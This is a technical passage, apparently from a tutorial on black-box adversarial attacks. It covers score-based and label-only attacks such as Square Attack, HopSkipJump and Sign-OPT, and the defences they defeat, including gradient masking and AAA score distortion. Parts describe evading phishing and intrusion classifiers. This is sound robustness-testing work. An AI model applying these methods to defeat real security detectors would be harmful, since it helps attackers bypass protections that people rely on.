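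The uniform colour helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives, so the effects of equal changes add up. In a block of 10 by 10 pixels with equal derivatives, a uniform change has 100 times the effect of changing one pixel. If each pixel's change had a random sign instead, the effects would mostly cancel, leaving about 8 times the effect of one pixel on average.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05. "Uniform" below means one sign per colour channel.

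| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | Uniform | Random pixels | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Uniform | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
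| Square | Uniform | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The square shape and the uniform colour together made the attack more than five times as fast. The stripes matter too, because convolutional networks are sensitive to fine, regular patterns. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded. Every version in the table succeeded on every image, so the comparison only measures speed on an easy target, and the ranking might be different on a defended model.

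Random search has been proved to reach a point where the gradient is close to zero, but the proof assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the perturbation, and an independent sign for each pixel, so it doesn't cover Square Attack as people run it. With uniform squares, convergence can fail. If the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, every 2 by 2 square of one colour has a net effect of zero to first order, so no such square reveals a useful direction. Even guaranteed convergence to a zero gradient would be of little use on a masked model, where the gradient may already be zero at the original image.

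*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of transfer and query-only attacks, also classes the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) as random search. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, built SimBA from a fixed set of directions at right angles to one another, which may be single pixel values or smooth, low-frequency waves. The attack picks an untried direction, adds a small step along it, and keeps the step if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step. On an undefended ResNet-50, SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries with pixels and 1,283 with waves. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) found that a set of directions built from the gradients of other networks did no better overall than the waves, which may be close to the best single fixed set. Because the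 directions are at right angles and never reused, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of exactly $s\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ accepted steps of size $s$. With the usual step of 0.2, it reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps. If that is the budget, SimBA then stalls, because it cannot undo bad early steps. Square Attack can change any part of the image repeatedly. At a Euclidean budget of 5, it failed on 0.7% of the ResNet-50 images, while SimBA with waves failed on 12.7%.

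### Results on masked image models

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested their attack on models on which PGD was known to perform poorly. The first row below is a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, attacked here within a Euclidean distance of 2. The other rows are two defences that keep logits small or similar to one another. Bandits is the attack from *Prior Convictions*, which estimates a gradient and reuses earlier estimates. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

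| Model | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, digits | 79.6 | 59.8 | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| Clean logit pairing, digits | 62.4 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, digits | 70.6 | 5.0 | 37.3 | 2.6 |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.2 |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 7.2 |

Square Attack outperformed a single PGD run and Bandits on all five models. On the Mądry model, it found adversarial examples for most of the images that PGD had missed with 100 restarts. On three of the other models, though, PGD was slightly or clearly stronger when it was run with many restarts (100 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on digits). Square Attack was run only once, with up to 20,000 queries. The gradients of these three models do lead to adversarial examples, but only from some starting points.

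Square Attack can benefit from restarts as well. On an adversarially trained digit classifier called TRADES, 50 runs of 20,000 queries each reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time. That 0.75-point improvement took a lot of computation, up to a million queries for each image that survived.

### Decision trees on four security datasets

The case for random search should be strongest on a model with no useful derivative. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a web address is longer than some threshold, and returns the value stored at the end of the path. A *random forest* averages the outputs of many trees. *XGBoost*, a widely used program, adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. In both cases, the score stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold,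 and then it jumps.

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) tested only neural networks. Their July follow-up, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, adds both kinds of tree model and three query-only attacks: ZOO, Square Attack, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels. The datasets cover phishing and legitimate web pages, network traffic (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT), and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021).

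The table gives the robustness index, which is the same average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 as in their step-size experiment.

| Dataset | Model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
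| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Square Attack was the strongest of the three on all eight models. On the phishing data, a tester who relied on ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was almost perfectly robust and clearly better than the random forest, but under Square Attack it was much worse. ZOO was weaker even though it was allowed 980 queries for each perturbation size on 48 features, against 150 for Square Attack.

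Rajhans and Khawarey blame the flat regions between thresholds, where ZOO's small differences come out as zero and give no direction for changing a feature. Square Attack makes changes as large as the budget permits. At a budget of 0.30, it can move a feature by 0.60 in one step, from one end of the allowed range to the other, and may cross several thresholds. With tabular features, there are no neighbouring pixels or convolutional filters for square-shaped changes to exploit, so the attack's advantage here probably comes mainly from the size of its changes.

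More queries didn't help ZOO on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarey raised the share of features ZOO sampled from 12% to 100% and, in a separate experiment, the number of steps from 20 to 200. XGBoost's index did not change in either case. Differences that are all zero would explain this, because sampling more features produces more zeros and repeating the measurement from the same point gives the same result. But on UNSW-NB15, sampling more features reduced XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, so some of the differences there did cross a threshold.

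They conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to flat prediction surfaces, but neither experiment varied the difference step, the setting most likely to matter. A step of 0.0001, as in the original ZOO, rarely reaches a threshold however often the attack repeats it, while a much wider step might. Measuring all 48 features with a central difference as wide as the perturbation budget takes 96 queries, fewer than Square Attack used. The random forest results also suggest that step width matters. The forests' surfaces are flat between thresholds too, yet ZOO had some success against all four, possibly because a forest of deep trees has more thresholds and therefore narrower flat regions. The study shows only that more queries at the same step don't help when the step is too narrow.

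Another of its results suggests that the differences were not all zero. Even when the label stayed the same, ZOO's perturbations substantially changed XGBoost's SHAP values, which explain a prediction by dividing it among the features. For a tree model, these values depend on which side of each threshold the input lies on. ZOO must therefore have pushed some features across thresholds without finding a combination that would change the label.

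The main comparison, between ZOO and Square Attack, is fairly stable. The table gives single runs, but over five random seeds their average gap on XGBoost was between 0.534 and 0.575 on each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035. The comparison with HopSkipJump is much less reliable, because that attack ran for only eight iterations with 20 samples each, and on 120 inputs instead of the 300 used for the others. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that HopSkipJump suffers when there are many features, since it came close to Square Attack on NF-ToN-IoT, which has 10 features, but fell far behind with XGBoost on HIKARI-2021, which has 83. A larger query budget might have closed part of that gap.

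Some of the perturbed records also couldn't exist. The attacks changed each feature separately, but in a real connection the number of bytes limits the number of packets, and vice versa. An intruder who can send only valid traffic has fewer options, so the index may understate robustness in practice. The problem is smaller for phishing, where the attacker builds the web page and controls most of its features. Accuracy without an attack is also suspiciously high on the last two datasets, at 0.998 or more, and Rajhans and Khawarey warn that some features may reveal the correct label.

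They then retrained the models on data that included Square Attack's adversarial examples. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928. A defender who tested only with ZOO would have thought the retraining did harm. The improvement might be partly specific to the attack used in training, although on UNSW-NB15 XGBoost also gained 0.081 under HopSkipJump.

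### Where the scores stop guiding the search

Random search can cross a flat region only if one of its proposals reaches the other side, because proposals within the region all return the same loss. SimBA uses the probability of the correct class, which rounds to exactly 1 for the ballot mark with logits of 49.218 and −48.582. Small changes don't alter that value, so SimBA would reject them all and never leave the original image. Square Attack compares logits, which still differ where the probabilities have rounded to the same value.

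A tester who can see only saturated probabilities doesn't have that option. Square Attack also rejects ties, so it would stay on its starting stripes and succeed only if changing a single square happened to flip the label. Accepting ties would let the search move further from the stripes, but without guidance from the loss. It helps to count how many proposals return exactly the same loss as the current best. If most do, high robust accuracy is weak evidence that the model is robust.

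Rounded scores cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places. If a change lowers the correct class's probability from 0.984 to 0.977, the service reports 0.98 both times, and the attack discards the change. Rounding hides the most progress near the top of the scale. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.9960 multiplies the odds of an error by about 40, but both values are reported as 1.00. The small squares late in the schedule usually change the score least, so an attack may progress well at first and then stall.

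An attack can still succeed when the model returns only some of its scores. Guo and colleagues used SimBA to attack Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that returned only its top labels and their scores. For each image, they minimised the highest score among the original top three labels. Within 5,000 queries per image, they removed all three labels from about 70% of 50 images.

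A defender can also change the scores on purpose. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes this kind of post-processing as a function $\mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}$ that stands between the real loss and the one that the attacker observes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{observe}}(x) = \mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(x)\big).$$

The label stays the same. An example is the defence AAA, from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, which is aimed directly at the rule of keeping whatever lowers the loss. It divides the margin into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the direction of change within each one. If the real margin between the predicted class and the runner-up is $l$, the midpoint of its interval is

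$$m = \Big(\Big\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \Big\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\Big)\tau,$$

and in the simplest version AAA adjusts the logits so that the reported margin is close to $2m - l$. With $\tau = 6$, the setting in their experiments, the formula gives the following.

| Real margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 |

When an attack reaches a real margin of 5.9, the reported margin is 0.1, so the attack appears to have almost succeeded. Any further progress raises the reported margin, so the attack rejects it. From there, the attack can succeed only if a single proposal produces a wrong label.

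On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, a network defended with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, while the best adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. AAA does not remove the network's adversarial examples, and its designers acknowledge that it does not improve worst-case robustness. They meant it to protect a deployed service from attackers who see only scores, and it may be useful for that. In a white-box test, however, it is gradient masking applied to the outputs, so the tester should read the logits before AAA changes them.

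A tester outside the service can look for this kind of interference by tracking the reported margin along a line from an image to any other image with a different label. On a model with continuous logits, the margin should shrink to zero where the label changes. Under this version of AAA, it would be close to 6 on both sides of the change. Chen, Huang and colleagues also designed a smoother version, with a sine curve, that makes the pattern harder to guess. Neither version hides where the label changes, so for an attack that uses only labels, the model is practically unchanged.

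## Attacking with labels alone

The defence AAA cannot hinder an attack that reads only labels, and neither can any other masking that distorts only scores or gradients. Let $S(z)$ be the highest score among the wrong classes at input $z$, minus the score of the correct class. The model is wrong when $S(z)$ is positive, and a label-only attack sees nothing but

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S(z) > 0, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

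Suppose two models assign the same label to every input but have very different scores and gradients. If the attack uses the same random numbers on both, it sends the same queries, receives the same replies and returns the same image.

Some defences also change the labels a model outputs. Thermometer encoding and JPEG compression alter the image before it reaches the network, which moves the decision boundary and can make it ragged. A zero gradient still cannot stop a label-only attack, but a ragged boundary can slow it down.

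Nearly every small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label the same, so queries close to the original reveal almost nothing. The useful information comes from queries near the *decision boundary*, the surface where the label changes. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an input that already has a different label, such as random noise or a photograph of a dog when the original shows a cat, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The input becomes an adversarial example only once it is within the perturbation budget.

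### Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack that worked on large image classifiers without a substitute model. The attack is a random walk along the decision boundary.

1. Draw every pixel value at random, and repeat until the model gives the picture a different label from the original's.
2. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction $a$ of the current distance from the original.
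3. Adjust the changed image so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This makes the change a sideways step. Query the model.
4. If the label is still wrong, move a small fraction $b$ of the distance towards the original and query again.
5. Keep the new image if its label is wrong, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
6. Adjust $a$ and $b$, and repeat from step 2 until $b$ has shrunk almost to zero.

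The attack sets $a$ by measuring what share of sideways steps keep the wrong label. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half should keep it. If far fewer do, the boundary bends within that length, so the attack shortens the step. It adjusts $b$ in the same way, based on how often the inward steps succeed.

On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack found smaller changes to ImageNet pictures than the Carlini–Wagner gradient attack did, but it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge.

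Brendel and colleagues then tried it on *defensive distillation*, a defence known to mask gradients. The defender trains a first network with a modified formula for turning logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a second network of the same design on the first one's probabilities, also at temperature $T$, then sets $T$ to 1 when the network is in use. Lowering $T$ to 1 has the same effect as multiplying the second network's logits by $T$, so the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes, as it did on the Atzmon model. Gradient attacks succeeded on almost every image before distillation and on 0.5% after it. When attackers computed the loss from the logits instead, the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

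Boundary Attack did not need this fix. The table shows the median Euclidean size of the changes the attack found, converted from the squared changes per pixel value that Brendel and colleagues report.

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.68 | 0.13 |
| Distilled | 1.81 | 0.20 |

FGSM failed on both distilled networks. Fooling the distilled CIFAR-10 network required changes about 50% larger than fooling the ordinary one, so distillation may have moved the boundary slightly further away. But a change of 0.20 spread over 3,072 pixel values averages less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

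### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards failed proposals and gets little information from them. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful proposals to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. For an original image $x$, the attack works as follows.

1. **Start.** Blend the original with random noise, and increase the share of noise until the label changes.
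2. **Find the boundary.** Query the midpoint between the original and the misclassified image. Keep whichever half of the line still has different labels at its two ends, and repeat. Each query halves the remaining length, so ten queries reduce it to $1/2^{10} = 1/1{,}024$ and locate the boundary to about one part in 1,000. Call the misclassified end $x_t$.
3. **Estimate the direction.** Draw $B$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1, query the model a small distance $\delta$ along each, and compute
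$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b.$$
4. **Step.** Scale $\hat{g}$ to length 1 and move along it from $x_t$ by the distance $\lVert x_t - x \rVert/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts the iterations. If the new point has the correct label, halve the step until it doesn't.
5. **Return.** Run another binary search from the new point towards the original, and continue from step 3.

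The estimate is the average of the directions tried, after reversing those that lead to the correct label. The components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, leaving a direction that points straight across the boundary into the misclassified region. A step in that direction moves the image further from the boundary, but it lets the next binary search approach the original from a better angle.

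When the limit is on the largest change to any pixel, the step uses only the sign of each entry in $\hat{g}$, and the binary search clips the pixel changes to smaller and smaller limits. The attack starts with 100 directions and increases the number in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. Its binary search also needs more than ten queries. On a CIFAR image with Euclidean distance, reaching the published tolerance of one part in about 170,000 takes 18 queries.

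Even so, $x_t$ is never exactly on the boundary, so one kind of vote may greatly outnumber the other. Chen and colleagues subtract the average vote from each vote before adding up the directions, which reduces the noise when the votes are uneven.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, which can be any real numbers, and the model is wrong wherever $3a + 4b > 5$. If the original image is $(0, 0)$, the nearest point on the boundary is $(0.6, 0.8)$, at a distance of 1.

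The attack starts from $(3, 0)$, which the model misclassifies. Ten queries locate the boundary near $(1.667, 0)$ to within 0.003. The attack then tries four directions from there.

| Direction | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | Wrong | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | Wrong | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | Wrong | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ |
| $(-0.8, -0.6)$ | Correct | $(0.8, 0.6)$ |

The contributions average to $(0.3, 0.6)$, which is about 10 degrees away from the true direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. In the first iteration, the step is as long as the current distance from the original, 1.667, and moves the point to $(2.41, 1.49)$. One query confirms that the label is still wrong. Ten more queries along the line back to the original locate the boundary near $(0.91, 0.56)$. After 25 label queries, the distance has fallen from 1.667 to 1.074.

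### What the theory assumes

Moving a finite distance $\delta$ biases the estimate, because the boundary may curve. Chen and colleagues bound this bias. Let $d$ be the number of pixel values, and suppose the gradient of $S$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $x_t$ is on the boundary, the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient satisfies

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}],\, \nabla S(x_t)\big) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\lVert \nabla S(x_t)\rVert^2}.$$

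A vote can be misleading only when its direction is almost parallel to the boundary, where a slight curve can change the label. The share of such directions shrinks as $\delta$ does, so the bound approaches 1. But in a large image, almost all random directions are close to parallel to the boundary, which is why the bound depends on $d$.

HopSkipJump therefore sets $\delta$ to $D/d$, where $D$ is the distance from the original to the point at which the last binary search began. The $d$ then cancels, leaving

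$$1 - \frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{L D}{\lVert \nabla S(x_t)\rVert}\right)^2.$$

If $L$ equals the length of the gradient, the bound is negative at a distance of 1, which makes it nearly uninformative, but it rises to 0.955 at a distance of 0.2. The bound applies to the average over all possible draws, and a single estimate from 100 directions is much noisier than that average.

A separate theorem shows that, for a two-class model and with the exact gradient in place of the estimate, the attack converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The theorem assumes that $S$ is smooth and that its gradient on the boundary never comes close to zero. There may be several such points, and the attack may not reach the nearest one.

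The theorems assume a non-zero gradient at the boundary, but they can still apply to a model that masks its gradient. The attack uses only the sign of $S$, so both theorems apply as long as *some* smooth function with a non-zero boundary gradient gives the same labels. If a model masks its gradient through very large logits, the same logits divided by a constant may be such a function. The assumptions are about the shape of the boundary, so a boundary made of steps and corners, as in a decision tree, doesn't satisfy them however the scores are written.

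### Tests on defended models

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defended classifiers of handwritten digits. One of the defenses, *region-based classification*, labels many random points around the image and takes a majority vote. The table shows the share of images on which the attack succeeded, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Defence | Largest pixel change of 0.3 | Euclidean distance of 3.0 |
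|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 86% (1,000), 99% (50,000) | 91% (2,000) |
| Region-based classification | 82% (2,000) | 93% (2,000) |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% (50,000) | – |

Distillation had little effect on the attack's speed. Against the region-based classifier, the attack did about as well as BPDA once it had 10,000 to 50,000 queries, although BPDA needs full access to the model. The classifier's random votes made labels near the boundary unreliable, so the attack had to use a less precise binary search, with a tolerance of 0.01.

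The adversarially trained network is a useful control because it resisted HopSkipJump on most images. HopSkipJump still did better on it than an iterative gradient attack, which succeeded on 7.4% of images. This is consistent with Square Attack's success on a digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, where PGD followed the gradients and found far fewer errors than existed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that masked gradients, random gradients and non-differentiable models do not stop HopSkipJump. Their evidence comes from images of digits, which are small and simple, and from a large perturbation budget of 0.3. The results do support their more modest recommendation to use HopSkipJump as a first step in testing a new defence.

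### Searching over directions

Another family of label-only attacks treats the problem as a choice of direction. For a direction $r$ from the original image, let

$$g(r) = \inf\Big\{\lambda > 0 : \phi\Big(x + \lambda \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}\Big) = +1\Big\},$$

which is the distance to the first misclassified point along that ray. If the ray never meets one, $g(r)$ is infinite. In the two-pixel example, $g$ is 1.667 along $(1, 0)$, 1.25 along $(0, 1)$ and 1 along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and it is infinite along $(-1, 0)$. The attack looks for the direction with the smallest value.

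Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) proposed this approach, called OPT, in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*. The distance $g$ to the boundary usually changes continuously with the direction, even though the label changes in jumps, so an attacker can measure $g$ by binary search and estimate its gradient from differences, as a score-based attack does with the loss. Cheng and colleagues also used OPT on gradient-boosted decision trees.

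Measuring $g$ is expensive. With ten queries per binary search, comparing 200 nearby directions takes about 2,000 queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces this to 200 by asking only whether each nearby direction is better or worse than the current one. For a random direction $u$ and a small $\sigma$, the attack queries

$$x + g(r)\,\frac{r + \sigma u}{\lVert r + \sigma u\rVert}.$$

This point is as far from the original as the current boundary point, but in a slightly different direction. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary is closer in that direction and the sign is $-1$. If the model classifies it correctly, the boundary is further away and the sign is $+1$. The attack multiplies each $u$ by its sign, sums the results to estimate the gradient of $g$, and moves $r$ the opposite way.

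Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, calculated how much accuracy this shortcut loses. With $q$ orthogonal random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is close to $\sqrt{2q/(\pi d)}$. For 200 directions on a CIFAR image, that is 0.20. Measuring the exact slope along the same directions would give 0.26, so keeping only the signs lowers the cosine by about a fifth. HopSkipJump's estimate has the same form, so its loss should be similar if the boundary is smooth. Once a label-only attack has reached the boundary, its directions are therefore not much worse than those of a score-based attack. Many of its extra queries are for reaching the boundary and finding it again after every step.

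*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) does not estimate gradients. It is designed for limits on the largest pixel change, so it considers only directions that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It starts with every value moving up, then tries reversing the direction for each half of the values, each quarter, and so on, keeping any reversal that brings the decision boundary closer. On several defences reported to have the best robust accuracy of their time, RayS measured a lower robust accuracy than PGD did, by as much as 28%. It can serve as a check for models that only appear robust.

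*ADBA* (2024) refines this search by comparing two candidate directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of measuring each one exactly. If only one direction causes a wrong label at the current distance, that direction is better. If both do, the attack reduces the distance until one fails.

In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the mix of coarse and fine patterns in the image to choose a better starting direction without using any queries. They also choose blocks that follow this direction's pattern, so that fewer blocks mix pixels that should move in opposite directions. They prove that a RayS-type search can approach the direction that FGSM uses. But the proof relies on the loss gradient, so it offers little assurance about a model whose gradient is zero.

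### Priors and momentum

A substitute model's gradient can guide label-only attacks as well as score-based ones. Ma and colleagues add this gradient, which they call a *prior*, to Sign-OPT. They find the substitute's boundary along the current direction and differentiate its logit margin there. This gives a gradient proportional to that of the substitute's own $g$, which they cannot differentiate directly because it comes from a binary search.

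The simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the prior as one more direction with a sign, so a very good prior gets no more weight than a random direction. The better version, Prior-OPT, first uses signs to combine all the random directions into a single vector. It then measures the slope along that vector and along the prior by binary search, and weights the two by those slopes. The paper's formulas give the following expected cosines with the true gradient for a CIFAR image, 200 directions and one prior.

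| Prior's cosine with the true gradient | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

With a perfect prior, Prior-Sign-OPT does worse than it would with no prior, because the 199 random directions outweigh the prior. Prior-OPT can use a good prior and wastes only a few queries on a useless one.

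Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, change how the attack uses its estimates. Their method, ARS-OPT, adds *momentum*, which means that earlier updates continue to influence later ones. Besides the current direction $r_t$, the attack keeps a second vector $m_t$ that accumulates past updates. It estimates the gradient at a point between the two,

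$$\tilde{r}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\, r_t + \alpha_t\, m_t,$$

and uses the result to update both. The weight $\alpha_t$ is between 0 and 1. The update of $m_t$ also corrects for the fact that random directions capture only a small part of the gradient. With 200 directions on a CIFAR image, they capture about 4% on average, so this update multiplies the estimate by 24.

Under ideal conditions, the gap to the best distance shrinks like $1/T^2$ after $T$ iterations, compared with $(\ln T)/T$ for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that $g$ is smooth and convex, which rules out separate local minima. A neural network's boundary may not meet these assumptions, so the practical gain has to be measured in experiments.

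PARS-OPT combines momentum with priors. The next table gives the average Euclidean change after 10,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet pictures for two undefended networks, the convolutional Inception-v4 and the transformer Swin.

| Attack | Substitute models | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 11.65 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 9.30 | 7.21 |
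| Prior-OPT | One | 4.03 | 9.62 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | 3.12 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT | One | 3.82 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 3.05 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin but did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4. How much a prior helps depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. A convolutional ResNet-50, the only substitute used for Swin at first, barely helped Prior-OPT. Adding ConViT, a transformer with some convolutional features, as a second substitute roughly halved the distance.

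Both teams also used adversarially trained substitutes to attack robustly trained networks, and their attacks needed smaller changes to the input than the attacks they were compared with. Robust training rarely masks gradients, so it remains unclear how much priors and momentum help against a model that does. A simplified copy of the defence might make an unusually good substitute. As with score-based attacks that use a substitute, the tester should also run an attack without one, such as HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT.

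### When label-only attacks stall

The attack may never find a starting point, because random noise can receive the same label as the original. This is especially likely if the model has only a few classes and assigns all noise to one of them. The tester can then start from a test image that the model labels differently, if there is one. Ray search has a similar problem, because a direction with infinite $g$ provides no information about where to search next. Random directions often have infinite $g$, so the attack should try many of them or start towards a real image. The tester should count inputs with no starting point as failures of the attack and report how many there were.

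Chen and colleagues warn that their attack may work poorly on a model with an extra "unknown" class for uncertain inputs, because that class widens the gap between ordinary classes. The tester must decide beforehand whether "unknown" counts as an error. If it does, the attack can follow the edge of the "unknown" region; otherwise it has to cross that region and may end up much further from the original input.

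If the boundary is jagged, the label may change several times along one line, and binary search will find one of the changes but not necessarily the closest. The votes around a boundary point may also reflect a tiny step in the boundary rather than its overall direction.

Chen and colleagues tried an extreme case, a random forest that sees only whether each pixel is above or below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.1, HopSkipJump brought about 96% of the digits within a Euclidean distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. With the threshold at 0.5, over 91% of the pixels must change by at least 0.4 to have any effect, because they start below 0.1 or above 0.9. The jagged boundary slowed HopSkipJump, which needed 25,000 queries to reach 99%. It slowed Boundary Attack more, leaving a median distance of 5 after the same number of queries.

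On a smooth CIFAR-10 network, the recommended $\delta$ gave a better direction than values 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. A jagged model may need a larger $\delta$ for the same reason that a zeroth-order attack needs a larger difference step. If nearly all the votes are the same, the tester should try several values of $\delta$.

Disconnected error regions are harder to detect. Suppose the two-pixel model also makes errors in a small disc with centre $(-0.4, 0)$ and radius 0.1. The disc's nearest point is 0.3 from the original image. HopSkipJump starting from $(3, 0)$ would follow the straight boundary and settle at a distance close to 1. At a budget of 0.5, the tester would wrongly count the image as robust.

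Real networks can also have several such endpoints. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image, and the runs ended at two different perturbations. These were similar in size, so it mattered little which one a run reached. Chen and colleagues suspect that HopSkipJump sometimes gets stuck in a poor local minimum when it starts from an arbitrary image of a chosen class. The remedy is to start from several images with different labels and keep the smallest perturbation. An adversarial image from a transfer attack is a good additional start, because it may be inside a pocket that the others miss. If the final distances differ greatly between starts, more starts will probably find smaller ones.

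### From distances to robust accuracy

These attacks return a distance for each image, while a robustness test asks for accuracy at a fixed budget. To convert one into the other, the tester counts the images that the model classified correctly at first and for which the attack found no error within the budget $\epsilon$. If $D_i$ is the smallest distance found for image $i$, and $n$ is the number of images in the test, then

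$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of initially correct images with } D_i > \epsilon}{n}.$$

If the attack never found a starting point for an image, its $D_i$ is infinite. Chen and colleagues express the same calculation as the original accuracy times one minus the attack's success rate. Their 11.0% success rate on the adversarially trained digit classifier corresponds to a robust accuracy of 87.58%.

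Suppose a model classifies nine of ten test images correctly. For eight of those nine, the attack finds altered versions that the model misclassifies, with largest pixel changes of 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 27 brightness steps out of 255. It finds none for the ninth.

| Budget | Images broken | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1 of 9 | 11% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 3 of 9 | 33% | 60% |
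| 16/255 | 6 of 9 | 67% | 30% |

One run therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. If only one budget matters, the tester can save queries by stopping on each image once its perturbation fits that budget, but the results are then little use for smaller budgets. A median distance gives only the budget at which the attack breaks half of the images, so it is not enough to compute the bound at other budgets.

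The attack must also minimise the same kind of distance that the budget limits. After 1,000 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump reached a median Euclidean distance of 0.56. That distance could come from changing one pixel value by 0.56 or all 3,072 by 0.01. If the budget limits the largest pixel change, the tester can still measure it in the final images, but an attack that minimises Euclidean distance will usually leave it larger than necessary and so overstate robustness. Boundary Attack has this problem because it works only with Euclidean distance, whereas HopSkipJump has one version for Euclidean distance and another for the largest pixel change.

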